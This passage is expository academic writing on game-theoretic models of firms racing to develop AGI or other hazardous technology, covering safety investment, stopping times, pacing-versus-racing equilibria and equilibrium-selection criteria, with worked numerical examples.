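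For three laboratories, Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which makes the right-hand side about 8.3 per cent a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of this. Two laboratories would devote 11 per cent of their computing power to this research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53 per cent. Three would devote 50 per cent, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and four would devote 95 per cent, the model's maximum, with a probability of 81 per cent. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would devote exactly half their computing power, and took the 75 per cent probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

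In this calculation, each laboratory contributes less to the hazard as others enter, so the total hazard at a given common research share stays the same. Gan also considers laboratories that each add a fixed hazard. In that case, another competitor can lead each laboratory to do less research, but total risk still rises with every addition up to five in the calculated cases.

Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In the example from the previous section, with d = 0.20, the safest equilibrium for two players has a total risk of 20 per cent. His condition gives the same result for three players, but for five it gives x = 1.71 instead of 2, and a risk of about 14 per cent. When there are many players, one player slightly relaxing safety is less likely to change who wins.

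Polborn contrasts this result with ordinary problems of shared harm, in which more participants usually make things worse. But the result depends on the size of the prize. His condition implies that a third player would make the safest equilibrium riskier if victory were worth more to each player than avoiding a catastrophe but losing.

These conclusions differ largely because the models make different assumptions about how each player contributes to the risk of disaster. In Polborn's game, a player who goes further than everyone else creates all of the additional risk, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main case, each laboratory has less influence on the total risk as the industry grows, and so less reason to hold back. A regulator would need to know which model fits the technology before judging whether a merger would reduce risk.

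### More resources for each competitor

Giving every firm more resources is different from dividing a fixed amount among more firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these extra resources always bring AGI sooner on average. The effect of these resources on the probability of disaster once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size, at which firms expect neither to gain nor to lose from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the paper's authors work, reports that more resources can improve safety when there are few firms. Each firm can then put more into safety as well as speed.

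The sign probably changes because of what a firm expects if the race goes on a little longer. Additional resources bring the end of the race nearer. If the firm expects to gain from AGI, a nearer end makes it more willing to stay in the race without hurrying, and it can spend more on safety. If it expects to lose from AGI, a nearer end worsens its position and gives it more reason to try to win. In the school's account, Dziuda explains that firms in a large market still race because they suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

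A rule that limits computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in a concentrated one. But this finding is only about the probability of disaster if AGI arrives. More resources may lower that probability but also bring the danger sooner.

Firms can also adjust when a rival slows down. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large relative to what a laboratory keeps without winning, but speed up when the prize is relatively small.

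### Deciding when to stop

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* cannot invest in safety, but each decides when to stop developing its technology for good. Until then, its technology advances by one unit per unit of time. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of catastrophe depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits.

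Suppose that one firm has already stopped. If the other stopped now, it would earn a profit of π per unit of time for ever, which at a discount rate of r is worth π/r. If it continues for a short interval dt, its profit grows by a proportion g dt, which adds g dt × π/r to its value. With probability λ dt a disaster destroys everything, an expected loss of λ dt × π/r. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

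g > λ.

The discount rate cancels because it affects the gain and the loss equally. The decision to continue depends on the proportional growth of profit, so a firm that already earns a lot may have less reason to go on. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms use the technology to cut production costs. They stop earlier in a larger market because their margins are already high and another cut adds proportionally less to profit.

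This rule puts a ceiling on the technology at the first point where g no longer exceeds λ for either of two firms that are level. If one firm stops there, the other sees this at once, has no reason to continue alone, and stops too. Each firm can therefore stop at the ceiling without being left behind, so neither goes past it in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The argument requires firms to observe each other immediately and to trust each other's rationality.

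In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the technology also always reaches at least the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a firm without an active rival.

Between these limits, an equilibrium can take two forms. Either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or they stop at different times and both stay below it. They cannot stop together any earlier, because a firm that expected its rival to stop then would prefer to go on alone for a while. If the hazard rises at every level of technology, the floor and the ceiling each fall or stay the same, so the adjustment works against the direct effect. Fudenberg and Koh do not calculate which effect is larger.

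### A contest in which adjustment outweighs the direct effect

One of their examples makes the comparison possible. Two firms share a prize that grows with technology. A firm at technology x, whose rival is at y, earns

A₀ exp(βx) × exp(γx)/(exp(γx) + exp(γy)).

Here A₀ is the initial size of the prize, β is the base growth rate and γ is the contest weight, which determines how strongly a lead affects each firm's share. When the firms are level, each has half of the prize, and a firm that moves slightly ahead raises its share at a proportional rate of γ/2. Its total proportional gain is then β + γ/2.

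Let β = 0.3 and γ = 1, so that the gain is 0.8. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at the rate κ = 0.4 (a different quantity from the κ in Gan's condition). The firms reach the ceiling when λ₀ exp(0.4t) = 0.8, or

t = ln(0.8/λ₀)/0.4.

This is 3.47 with an initial hazard of 0.2 and 1.73 with an initial hazard of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh use these values of β, γ and κ to draw their graphs and do not offer them as estimates of real quantities. The calculations of total risk that follow are not theirs, and only combine their ceiling with the formula for survival.

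If the firms stop at t, the accumulated hazard is

∫₀ᵗ λ₀ exp(0.4s) ds = (λ₀/0.4) × (exp(0.4t) − 1).

For λ₀ = 0.2 and t = 3.47, the exponential term is 4, so the accumulated hazard is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 and the total risk is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 77.7 per cent. If the initial hazard doubles to 0.4, the firms stop at 1.73, where the exponential term is 2, so the accumulated hazard falls to 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. If they still stopped at 3.47, the accumulated hazard would double to 3.

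| Initial hazard | Stopping point | Accumulated hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 1.5 | 77.7% |
| 0.4, without adjustment | 3.47 | 3.0 | 95.0% |
| 0.4, with adjustment | 1.73 | 1.0 | 63.2% |

The direct effect raises total risk by 17.3 percentage points and the adjustment effect lowers it by 31.8, so total risk falls by 14.5 points. The type of equilibrium does not change. The firms still race until they reach the ceiling, but the ceiling is lower.

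The fall is so large because doubling the initial hazard is the same as starting the race further along the same hazard curve. With λ₀ = 0.2, the hazard rate takes 1.73 units of time to reach 0.4, so firms that start at λ₀ = 0.4 avoid the risk of catastrophe during that time. In both cases the firms stop at the same rate, 0.8, because the proportional gain from going further is constant when they are level.

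Competition accounts for much of the risk. If the prize were always divided equally (γ = 0), the proportional gain would be only 0.3. With λ₀ = 0.2, the firms would stop at about 1.01, and the total risk would be 22 per cent instead of 77.7 per cent.

The calculation assumes that both firms stop at the ceiling. At a discount rate of 0.1, they do so in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, in which one firm is chosen in advance to stop first and picks its best date. When the contest weight is above about 1.8, that firm stops earlier and neither reaches the ceiling. Doubling the initial hazard also lowers total risk at the floor, from 43.6 to 36.5 per cent. But the bounds alone do not rule out a rise. If firms that had stopped near the floor went to the ceiling after the hazard doubled, this equilibrium-set effect would raise the risk from about 44 to 63 per cent.

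Total risk here is the probability of a disaster over the whole race, however long it lasts. By time 1.73, the more dangerous technology has caused a disaster with probability 63.2 per cent and the less dangerous one with probability 39.3 per cent. The less dangerous technology has the higher total risk only because the firms keep developing it for another 1.73 units of time.

The firms prefer the less dangerous technology. At a discount rate of 0.1, each expects a payoff of about 3.64 times A₀ when the initial hazard is 0.2, and about 3.27 times A₀ when it is 0.4. The greater risk comes later and leads to a larger prize, whereas in the two-developer game a lower total risk always made both players better off.

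### When the direct effect is larger

How strongly firms adjust depends on how fast the hazard and the proportional gain are converging when they stop. Let k be the rate at which the hazard is growing at the stopping point, δ the rate at which the proportional gain is shrinking there, and Λ the accumulated hazard. If the hazard rises by 1 per cent at every level of technology, Λ also rises by 1 per cent for a fixed stopping point. But the firms stop earlier by about 0.01/(k + δ), which removes a hazard of 0.01λ/(k + δ). Adjustment therefore outweighs the direct effect of a small change when

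λ/(k + δ) > Λ.

In the score contest with an initial hazard of 0.2, the left side is 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the right side is 1.5. If the proportional gain had been shrinking by more than about 13 per cent per unit of technology when the firms stopped, a slight increase in danger would have raised total risk.

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples can show this reversal. Let the hazard rate be constant at λ₀, and let the proportional gain from further development be 2 exp(−t), whatever the rival has done. The floor and the ceiling then coincide, so in every equilibrium the firms develop the technology to t = ln(2/λ₀). With a hazard rate of 0.2, they stop at 2.30 and the total risk is 36.9 per cent. If the rate doubled to 0.4 and they still stopped at 2.30, the risk would be 60.2 per cent. Instead they stop at 1.61, which lowers the risk to 47.5 per cent and offsets a little over half of the direct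 effect of the higher hazard rate.

In this second example, each advance adds less to the firms' profits than the one before, which gives them a reason to stop that has little to do with danger. Greater danger therefore changes their stopping point less. As the hazard rate rises, total risk increases to 52 per cent at a rate of about 0.74, then falls continuously to zero at a rate of 2, beyond which the firms never start. As in the two-developer game, total risk is highest at an intermediate level of danger, but here it does not jump on either side of the peak.

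## When racing, restraint or both are equilibria in a race over time

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can never restart, but in their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can slow down, pause and speed up again until a disaster ends the race. Restraint is therefore a choice each firm has to keep making, and its value depends on what the rival will do later. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of danger, in the same order as in the two-developer game, and an exact formula for each boundary between them.

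### The race and its hazard

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which to increase its capability A. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed rises faster than the threshold. Let D be the distance of the more advanced firm above the threshold. The hazard rate λ(D) is zero up to the threshold. It may jump to a positive value just above the threshold, and beyond that it never falls and never rises at an increasing rate.

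Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

per unit of time, and firm 2 earns the same with the capabilities exchanged. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, the profits of both grow when they advance together. Both discount the future at a rate r, which exceeds α − β so that a joint race has a finite value.

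Each firm can see and respond to the other's capability without delay. Pacing is harder to sustain if progress stays hidden for a while. If two firms above the threshold pause, they remain exposed until the threshold catches up, whereas a stop in *Racing to Ruin* ends the danger.

### Two profiles of strategies

Under the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every situation. If both start at the threshold, they are (1 − g)t above it after time t.

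The pacing profile is more complicated, because it has to specify what the firms do from any starting point:

- Two level firms race if they are below the threshold. Once on it, they advance at speed g and stay there. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them, and if they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, given that the follower is racing. It may pace, pause, race for ever, or race for a while and then pause.

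To compare the two profiles, start both firms level on the threshold and measure payoffs per unit of initial profit. If both pace, they face no hazard and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so each expects

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but they must also survive. Each then expects

R = ∫₀^∞ exp(−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)) dt,

where Λ(t) is the hazard accumulated by time t. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the whole hazard schedule in one number, the effective hazard λₑ. It is the constant hazard rate that would make a joint race worth exactly as much as it is under the actual schedule:

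R = 1/(r − α + β + λₑ).

If the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that rate.

### The lower cutoff

Suppose that two firms are level on the threshold and one decides to race for ever. Its rival cannot go any faster, so the racing firm is always at the frontier, and it faces the hazard of a joint race whatever the rival does. Its profit is lowest if the rival races too, because a slower rival would take less of its business. By racing, a firm can therefore guarantee itself at least R. If P is smaller than R, no firm will agree to pace for ever. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

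r − g(α − β) ≤ r − α + β + λₑ, which simplifies to λₑ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the threshold's speed.

When the condition holds, the pacing profile is a Markov-perfect equilibrium. A firm can't do better by trying to race ahead while its rival paces. Under the profile, the rival races as soon as it falls behind, and since it can match any speed, the faster firm never gets ahead. A firm that is level with its rival therefore chooses a speed for both of them, and the best common speed on the threshold is g.

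### The upper cutoff

Now suppose the rival races whatever happens. A firm that is level with it gains nothing by slowing down, because the rival advances the frontier anyway and the hazard stays the same. But a leading firm that is exactly on the threshold can keep the hazard at zero by pacing until the rival catches up.

While it paces, its own progress raises its profit at the rate gα and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. After discounting, the profit shrinks at the rate B = r + β − gα. If the leader paces for a time h and then races, it expects (1 − exp(−Bh))/B from the first phase and exp(−Bh)R from the second. Compared with racing at once, it gains

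(1 − exp(−Bh)) × (1/B − R).

This is positive when R is less than 1/B, which is the same as

λₑ > (1 − g)α.

Above that cutoff, a leader on the threshold prefers to pace briefly even if its rival will never slow down, so the racing profile is not a Markov-perfect equilibrium. At or below the cutoff, racing is a best response to a rival that races in every situation, so the profile is an equilibrium.

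The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is harmed less by its rival's progress, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, its rival's progress harms it as much as before, so it loses the full (1 − g)α. The coexistence region between the cutoffs has width (1 − g)β, so it would disappear if the firms' progress did not harm each other (β = 0).

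### A worked example

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The lower cutoff is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Pacing from a tie on the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, whatever the hazard. An effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Racing is then worth 1/(2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3448, so both firms would be better off if both paced.

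Fudenberg and Koh use these values to show why neither firm can bring that about alone. Their leader is on the threshold at 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the gap closes at a speed of 1/2, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well. The discount rate B is 3, and the slowdown is worth

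(1 − exp(−0.6))/3 + exp(−0.6) × 0.3448 = 0.3396,

which is less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately. The leader has bought a short period of safety and lost its lead. If the follower will instead pace once it has caught up, the last factor becomes 0.4 and the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader's first move is identical in the two cases, and only the expected sequel makes it a mistake in one and a good choice in the other.

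A constant hazard rate makes the total risk easy to calculate. A joint race never ends, so at any positive hazard rate it is certain to lead to disaster eventually. The comparison therefore needs a fixed date, and the table uses date 2, starting with both firms on the threshold.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Which profiles are equilibria | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Probability of disaster by date 2 |
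|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Racing | 0.408 | 0.400 | 59% |
| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.345 | 0.400 | 83% or 0 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | 0.323 | 0.400 | 0 under pacing |

If danger doubles from 0.45 to 0.9 and the firms keep racing, the probability of disaster by date 2 rises by 24 percentage points. The whole increase is a direct effect, because firms already developing at full speed do not adjust their speed. If the firms switch to pacing instead, an equilibrium-set effect of −83 points more than cancels this increase. Either result is possible under these payoffs.

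At a hazard of 0.45, both firms prefer the joint race, though only by a small margin.

### The hazard schedule and patience

The effective hazard is an average of the hazard rates that the firms would meet during a joint race. The weight on each date is the expected profit at that date, after discounting and allowing for the chance that a disaster has already happened. From this, Fudenberg and Koh derive two results about the regions. If the hazard rate rises at some distances above the threshold and falls at none, the effective hazard rises or stays the same. If the firms become more patient, the later dates get more weight, and these are the dates at which the firms are furthest above the threshold. Neither change affects the cutoffs, so both favour pacing. (Faster safety progress does too, but it moves the cutoffs as well.)

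With a constant hazard, patience makes no difference. With a rising hazard, it can take the firms through all three regimes. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the lone slowdown, the hazard rate is proportional to the distance above the threshold, at about 6.41 per unit of distance. Keeping that technology and changing only the discount rate gives the following:

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
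|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 6 | 0.53 | Racing and pacing |
| 8 | 0.41 | Racing |

Two firms that raced would run the same risk in every row. The effective hazard therefore depends on the firms' attitude to time as well as on the technology's danger, meaning the whole schedule of hazard rates.

At a discount rate of 3, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the hazard rises by between about 2.9 and 7.5 per unit of distance. The effective hazard increases less than proportionally with this slope. Doubling the slope from 6.41 would raise the effective hazard from 0.9 to only 1.44, because racing firms would be less likely to survive to the later, more dangerous dates, which would then count for less.

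The effective hazard also does not measure total risk. At a discount rate of 3, a constant hazard of 0.9 and the rising hazard with a slope of 6.41 have the same effective hazard, so they fall in the same regime and make racing equally attractive. By date 0.2, a joint race would have caused a disaster with a probability of 16 per cent under the constant hazard and 6 per cent under the rising one. By date 2, the probabilities would be 83 and 99.8 per cent, respectively. Because the firms discount the future, the lower early risk under the rising hazard offsets the higher risk later. A regulator who cared about survival to date 2 would rank the two technologies differently from the firms.

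### Starting with a lead or above the threshold

The pacing profile is an equilibrium throughout the two upper regimes, but it does not lead to pacing from every starting point.

Consider first a leader on the threshold, again with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and a constant hazard. If the leader waits for a follower at a distance G, it expects

1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3) × exp(−6G),

which falls as the gap widens, since a large lead is worth more and takes longer to close. The leader compares this with R. When the hazard is 0.9, it waits if the follower is no more than 0.29 behind. When the hazard is 0.6, it waits only if the gap is below about 0.04, and otherwise races for ever. Above the upper cutoff of 1.0, it waits however large its lead. This also gives the follower a reason to hurry, because the leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is close.

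With a lead of 0.1, the leader's choice changes at a hazard of about 0.70. Just below that level, both firms race and the probability of disaster by date 2 is about three quarters. Just above it, the leader paces, the follower catches up, and the probability is zero. The jump occurs because the leader is indifferent at the threshold between two very different courses of action. Total risk can therefore jump while the firms stay within one kind of equilibrium, since the pacing profile is an equilibrium on both sides. A test that considers ever smaller changes in danger would misclassify this case as a move between equilibria.

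A start above the threshold is worse for restraint, because the firms have to wait in danger. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms at a distance D expect 0.345 from racing. If they pause until the threshold reaches them and then pace, they expect

0.256 + 0.144 × exp(−7.8D).

The two are equal at D = 0.062. Beyond that point, even firms following the pacing profile race forever. Firms that raced from the threshold would reach D = 0.062 in about an eighth of a unit of time, so a short lapse would be enough to remove the reason for returning to safety. Firms at D = 0.05 do pause, but they face a risk of almost 9 per cent while they wait.

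Greater danger can make such firms pause, but still greater danger can make them race again. Suppose they are level and 0.1 above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.9 they race. At 10 they pause, because a joint race would be worth very little. At 100 they race again, because they would almost certainly not survive the wait and might as well take the higher profits while they last.

When the hazard rises with distance, a leader may also choose to race first and pause later. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 0.9 in which the effective hazard, about 0.202, is just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. The leader starts above the threshold, races a little further, and then pauses. The follower catches up while both are still above the threshold, and they wait together for it to reach them and then pace. The outcome is eventually safe, but the firms first go through a period of avoidable risk.

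### What the upper regime does not rule out

Above the upper cutoff, the racing profile is not a Markov-perfect equilibrium because a leader on the threshold would deviate from it. Two firms that start level and both race never reach that position. Along their path, neither can lower the hazard by slowing down alone, however high the hazard is, so a joint race from a tie is still a Nash equilibrium at any level of danger. Markov-perfect equilibrium excludes the racing profile only because strategies must be optimal in every situation, including those the race never reaches.

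In the two-developer game, restraint becomes dominant at high levels of danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's race it is never dominant for two firms that are level, because a follower adds no risk. Their theorem shows that one particular profile stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α and that the pacing profile remains one, but it does not show that every other equilibrium is safe.

### When firms remember the past

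Fudenberg and Koh also consider all subgame-perfect equilibria, including those in which the firms respond to each other's past conduct.

The natural candidate is a grim trigger, in which both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever after any departure. The threat to race must be credible, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, however far the firms go. Suppose that α = 2 and the hazard rate is constant at 0.9. A firm that ends one unit of capability short of what it could have reached loses 2 units of log profit. It reduces the accumulated hazard by at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and by nothing if its rival is ahead. A firm therefore always does better to race against a rival that races, which makes the threat credible. At a hazard rate of 1.1, the reduction could reach 2.2, so the threat is no longer credible in every situation.

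Under this assumption, permanent pacing is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing, starting from every level the threshold will reach. The result holds for any smooth profits that grow at a proportional rate of at least α with a firm's own progress and do not grow with its rival's. For the exponential profits of the main model, the condition is again λₑ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

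Memory therefore does not extend the range of danger in which permanent pacing is possible, because a firm can always get R by racing, however it is punished. At a hazard of 0.45, for example, each firm can get 0.408 by racing and only 0.400 by pacing, so the threat of punishment cannot make both firms pace.

Memory does allow firms to cooperate in taking risks. Within the coexistence region, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms with a constant hazard λ can both do strictly better than by pacing if r + λ is less than α. The firms take turns racing while the other waits, and any departure from this pattern leads to a permanent race. The condition means that a firm's expected profit grows during its own turn even after discounting and allowing for disaster, so a waiting firm can expect a large gain from its next turn.

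The condition fails at r = 3 but holds, for example, at r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, with the other values unchanged. Racing is then worth 1.25 and pacing 1.43. In Fudenberg and Koh's construction, the first firm's turn lasts until its expected discounted profit has grown by a factor of exp(α − r), which takes 0.8/0.2 = 4 units of time. The hazard accumulated over that turn alone is 2.4, which implies a 91 per cent probability of disaster. Yet each firm's expected payoff from the arrangement is more than 5. That payoff is so high in large part because profits grow exponentially without limit, but the example shows that firms may coordinate perfectly well and still settle on something much more dangerous than pacing.

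### Bounds that hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium

At low levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh can sometimes exclude everything except racing. They need the effective hazard to be below the lower cutoff and also

r + λₑ > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold then leads to a permanent joint race. Each firm can guarantee itself R, so in equilibrium the two together must expect at least 2R. Under the conditions, a joint race gives them 2R in total, and every other course of development gives them less.

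The second condition is there because unequal firms can earn more in total than equal ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, two firms that start level earn more in total after 0.48 units of time if only one has raced than if both have. Firms that are patient enough might therefore earn more by arranging who leads and when than by both racing, but heavy discounting makes such an arrangement unattractive.

In the worked example, r + λₑ is 3.45 at a hazard of 0.45, but the right-hand side of the condition is 5, so the theorem does not apply. Permanent pacing is still impossible in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, because either firm would rather race. Other outcomes may exist, however, so the 59 per cent in the table is the probability of disaster by date 2 under the racing profile only. At a discount rate of 5 the condition would hold, and the 59 per cent would apply to every subgame-perfect equilibrium,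 since a constant hazard gives the same cutoffs at any discount rate.

For high levels of danger, Fudenberg and Koh derive a ceiling on risk from a guaranteed payoff that can exceed R. If one firm pauses at a tie and its rival moves ahead, the rival can then wait for the threshold and pace along it for a time, so in equilibrium it must expect at least what that safe option would give. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so whatever keeps the rival's prospects good also protects the firm that paused. Repeating the argument with the roles reversed improves the guarantee. An outcome with too much accumulated hazard would give the firms less than they can guarantee themselves, so it cannot occur in equilibrium.

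The argument requires r to be greater than α and g to be greater than 1/2, which narrowly excludes the worked example. Even where it applies, it sometimes gives little protection. Let g be 0.9 and keep α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, which makes the upper cutoff 0.2. At a constant hazard of 10, fifty times the cutoff, the guarantee is no better than R and excludes nothing. At a hazard of 20, the guarantee is worth about 0.0495, compared with 0.0455 for racing, so a permanent joint race is impossible in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. But the ceiling on the probability of disaster first falls below the risk of a joint race at about date 0.23, when both are already 99 per cent. Firms that discount the future at this rate can get most of the guaranteed payoff from early profits, and a disaster soon afterwards takes away little of that payoff.

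## Which equilibrium is played when there are several

In the two-developer game with L = 1, when danger is between 0.25 and 0.333, each developer's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Neither can therefore work out whether to race from the payoffs alone, even if it knows all of them. Game theorists have several theories about whether racing or restraint will prevail. These place the switch from racing to restraint at different levels of danger, and so imply different maximum levels of total risk.

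### The critical belief

Suppose developer A thinks that B will race with probability q. Let a be what A gains by holding back instead of racing if B holds back, and let b be what A gains by racing instead of holding back if B races. A does better to race when

qb > (1 − q)a, which simplifies to q > a/(a + b).

The right-hand side is A's critical belief. In the two-developer game,

a = p(1 + L) − 1/2 and a + b = (L + 1/2)p²,

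so with L = 1 the critical belief is (2p − 0.5)/(1.5p²).

| Danger p | Gain from restraint if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 20% |
| 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 51% |
| 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 74% |
| 0.32 | 0.140 | 0.014 | 91% |

If both developers race anyway, raising danger from 0.26 to 0.30 increases total risk only from 45 to 51 per cent. But it raises the critical belief, the probability of the rival racing above which a developer will race too, from 20 to 74 per cent. A developer who thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to race will therefore race at 0.26 and hold back at 0.30, switching at about 0.287.

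The critical belief rises so fast because a + b is small. This sum measures how much more attractive racing becomes when the rival races too. It comes only from the case in which both attempts go wrong, since the other cases cancel out. In that case A's failure does it no further harm, because B's failure alone would ruin them both. At p = 0.3, the probability that both attempts go wrong is only 9 per cent.

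Game theorists use the same idea to compare equilibria. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define the strength of an equilibrium by how confident a player must be that the others will play their part before it should play its own. At p = 0.3, the required probability is 74 per cent for mutual racing and 26 per cent for mutual restraint.

A similar calculation works for the race over time in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the worked example, the leader gains by waiting if the follower then paces and loses slightly if the follower races on, so it should race only if it thinks the follower is more than about 83 per cent likely to race on. Two firms that are level on the safety threshold risk even less by pacing, because if one starts to race, the other can match it and lose nothing. Restraint looks riskier in the two-developer game because each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's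 choice.

### Payoff dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria to choose between equilibria. One is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. The idea is that rational players will not settle for an outcome they all like less.

This criterion selects restraint throughout the coexistence region. Mutual restraint gives each developer a payoff of 0.5, while mutual racing gives each between −0.16 and −0.33. In this game, it therefore gives the same total-risk curve as reporting the safest equilibrium, as Stafford and colleagues do.

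Payoff dominance doesn't account for what happens to a player who wrongly predicts the other's choice. At p = 0.26, a developer that holds back gains 0.02 if its rival does the same and loses 0.081 if its rival races. Even a developer that much prefers mutual restraint may not want to take that risk.

Talking beforehand may not help much. A developer that plans to race at p = 0.26 gets 0.48 if its rival holds back and −0.18 if its rival races. It therefore wants restraint from its rival as much as a cautious developer does, and has the same reason to promise restraint itself. So a developer that hears such a promise learns little about what its rival will do.

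Payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, does not always favour safety either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can sometimes expect more from taking turns to race than from pacing, so payoff dominance would rule out pacing even though the first turn alone is very likely to end in disaster.

### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion is risk dominance, which compares how much the players lose by deviating from each equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the best one for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to make either choice. In the two-developer game, restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the critical belief is above one half, or equivalently, when *a* is larger than *b*.

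At p = 0.26, a developer with this even-handed belief expects 0.151 from racing and 0.12 from holding back, so racing is risk-dominant. At p = 0.30, it expects 0.068 from racing and 0.1 from holding back, so restraint is. The switch comes where a = b, or

1.5p² − 4p + 1 = 0,

which gives p = 0.279. Just below this point both developers race, and total risk is about 48 per cent.

Risk dominance can disagree with payoff dominance because it doesn't depend on harm that a developer suffers regardless of its own choice. Suppose each developer would also lose a valuable export market if its rival raced, whether or not it raced itself. Mutual racing would then be even worse for both, but a and b would stay the same, and so would the cutoff of 0.279.

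The main objection to risk dominance is that it assumes each developer thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. A developer who has just learned that its rival is hiring hundreds of engineers has no reason to think so. To justify risk dominance, one has to explain why players would come to hold this belief, or behave as if they did. Harsanyi and Selten also gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, so their own theory would select restraint between 0.25 and 0.279.

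### Slightly different estimates of danger

One explanation is that players have slightly different information about the game. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied what they call global games, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. They proved that in games with two players and two choices, vanishingly small errors force the players to make the risk-dominant choice. The proof assumes only that players repeatedly rule out strategies that cannot be worth using.

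Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the reasoning with an investment example, and the same steps work for the two-developer game. Suppose neither developer knows p, and each initially considers every value of p equally likely. Each then makes a private estimate of p, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.01.

A developer whose estimate is below 0.25 will race whatever it expects of its rival, and one whose estimate is above about 0.333 will hold back. A developer whose estimate is exactly 0.25 would be indifferent if it were sure that its rival would hold back. But its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and the rival would race if its estimate were lower. The developer therefore thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to race, which makes racing the better choice. The same argument applies to slightly higher estimates,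 up to about 0.261.

Both developers can work this out, so each knows that the other will race on any estimate below 0.261. That makes racing the better choice up to about 0.267, and repeating the step raises the limit to about 0.271, and so on. The same reasoning works downwards from high estimates. Developers with estimates above 0.333 hold back, so those with estimates above about 0.316 should too, and then those above about 0.304. The two limits meet at about 0.278. A developer with that estimate thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, because the rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own. As the errors in the estimates shrink towards zero, the meeting point approaches the risk-dominance cutoff of 0.279.

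For larger groups whose members all have the same payoffs, Morris and Shin obtain a similar rule. Each player acts as if the share of others making a given choice were equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Players can follow this rule without going through all the rounds of reasoning.

Private estimates also change the shape of the total-risk curve. With errors of 0.01, total risk is about 44 per cent when the true danger is 0.26, 22 per cent when it is 0.28 and 6 per cent when it is 0.29. Risk falls steeply but does not jump, because the developers gradually become less likely to receive an estimate that makes them race. There is now only one equilibrium, so the fall is an adjustment effect, although with very small errors an observer could hardly distinguish it from a switch between equilibria. At p = 0.28, there is also an almost even chance that exactly one developer races.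 This could not happen in equilibrium if both knew p and neither chose at random.

#### Public information

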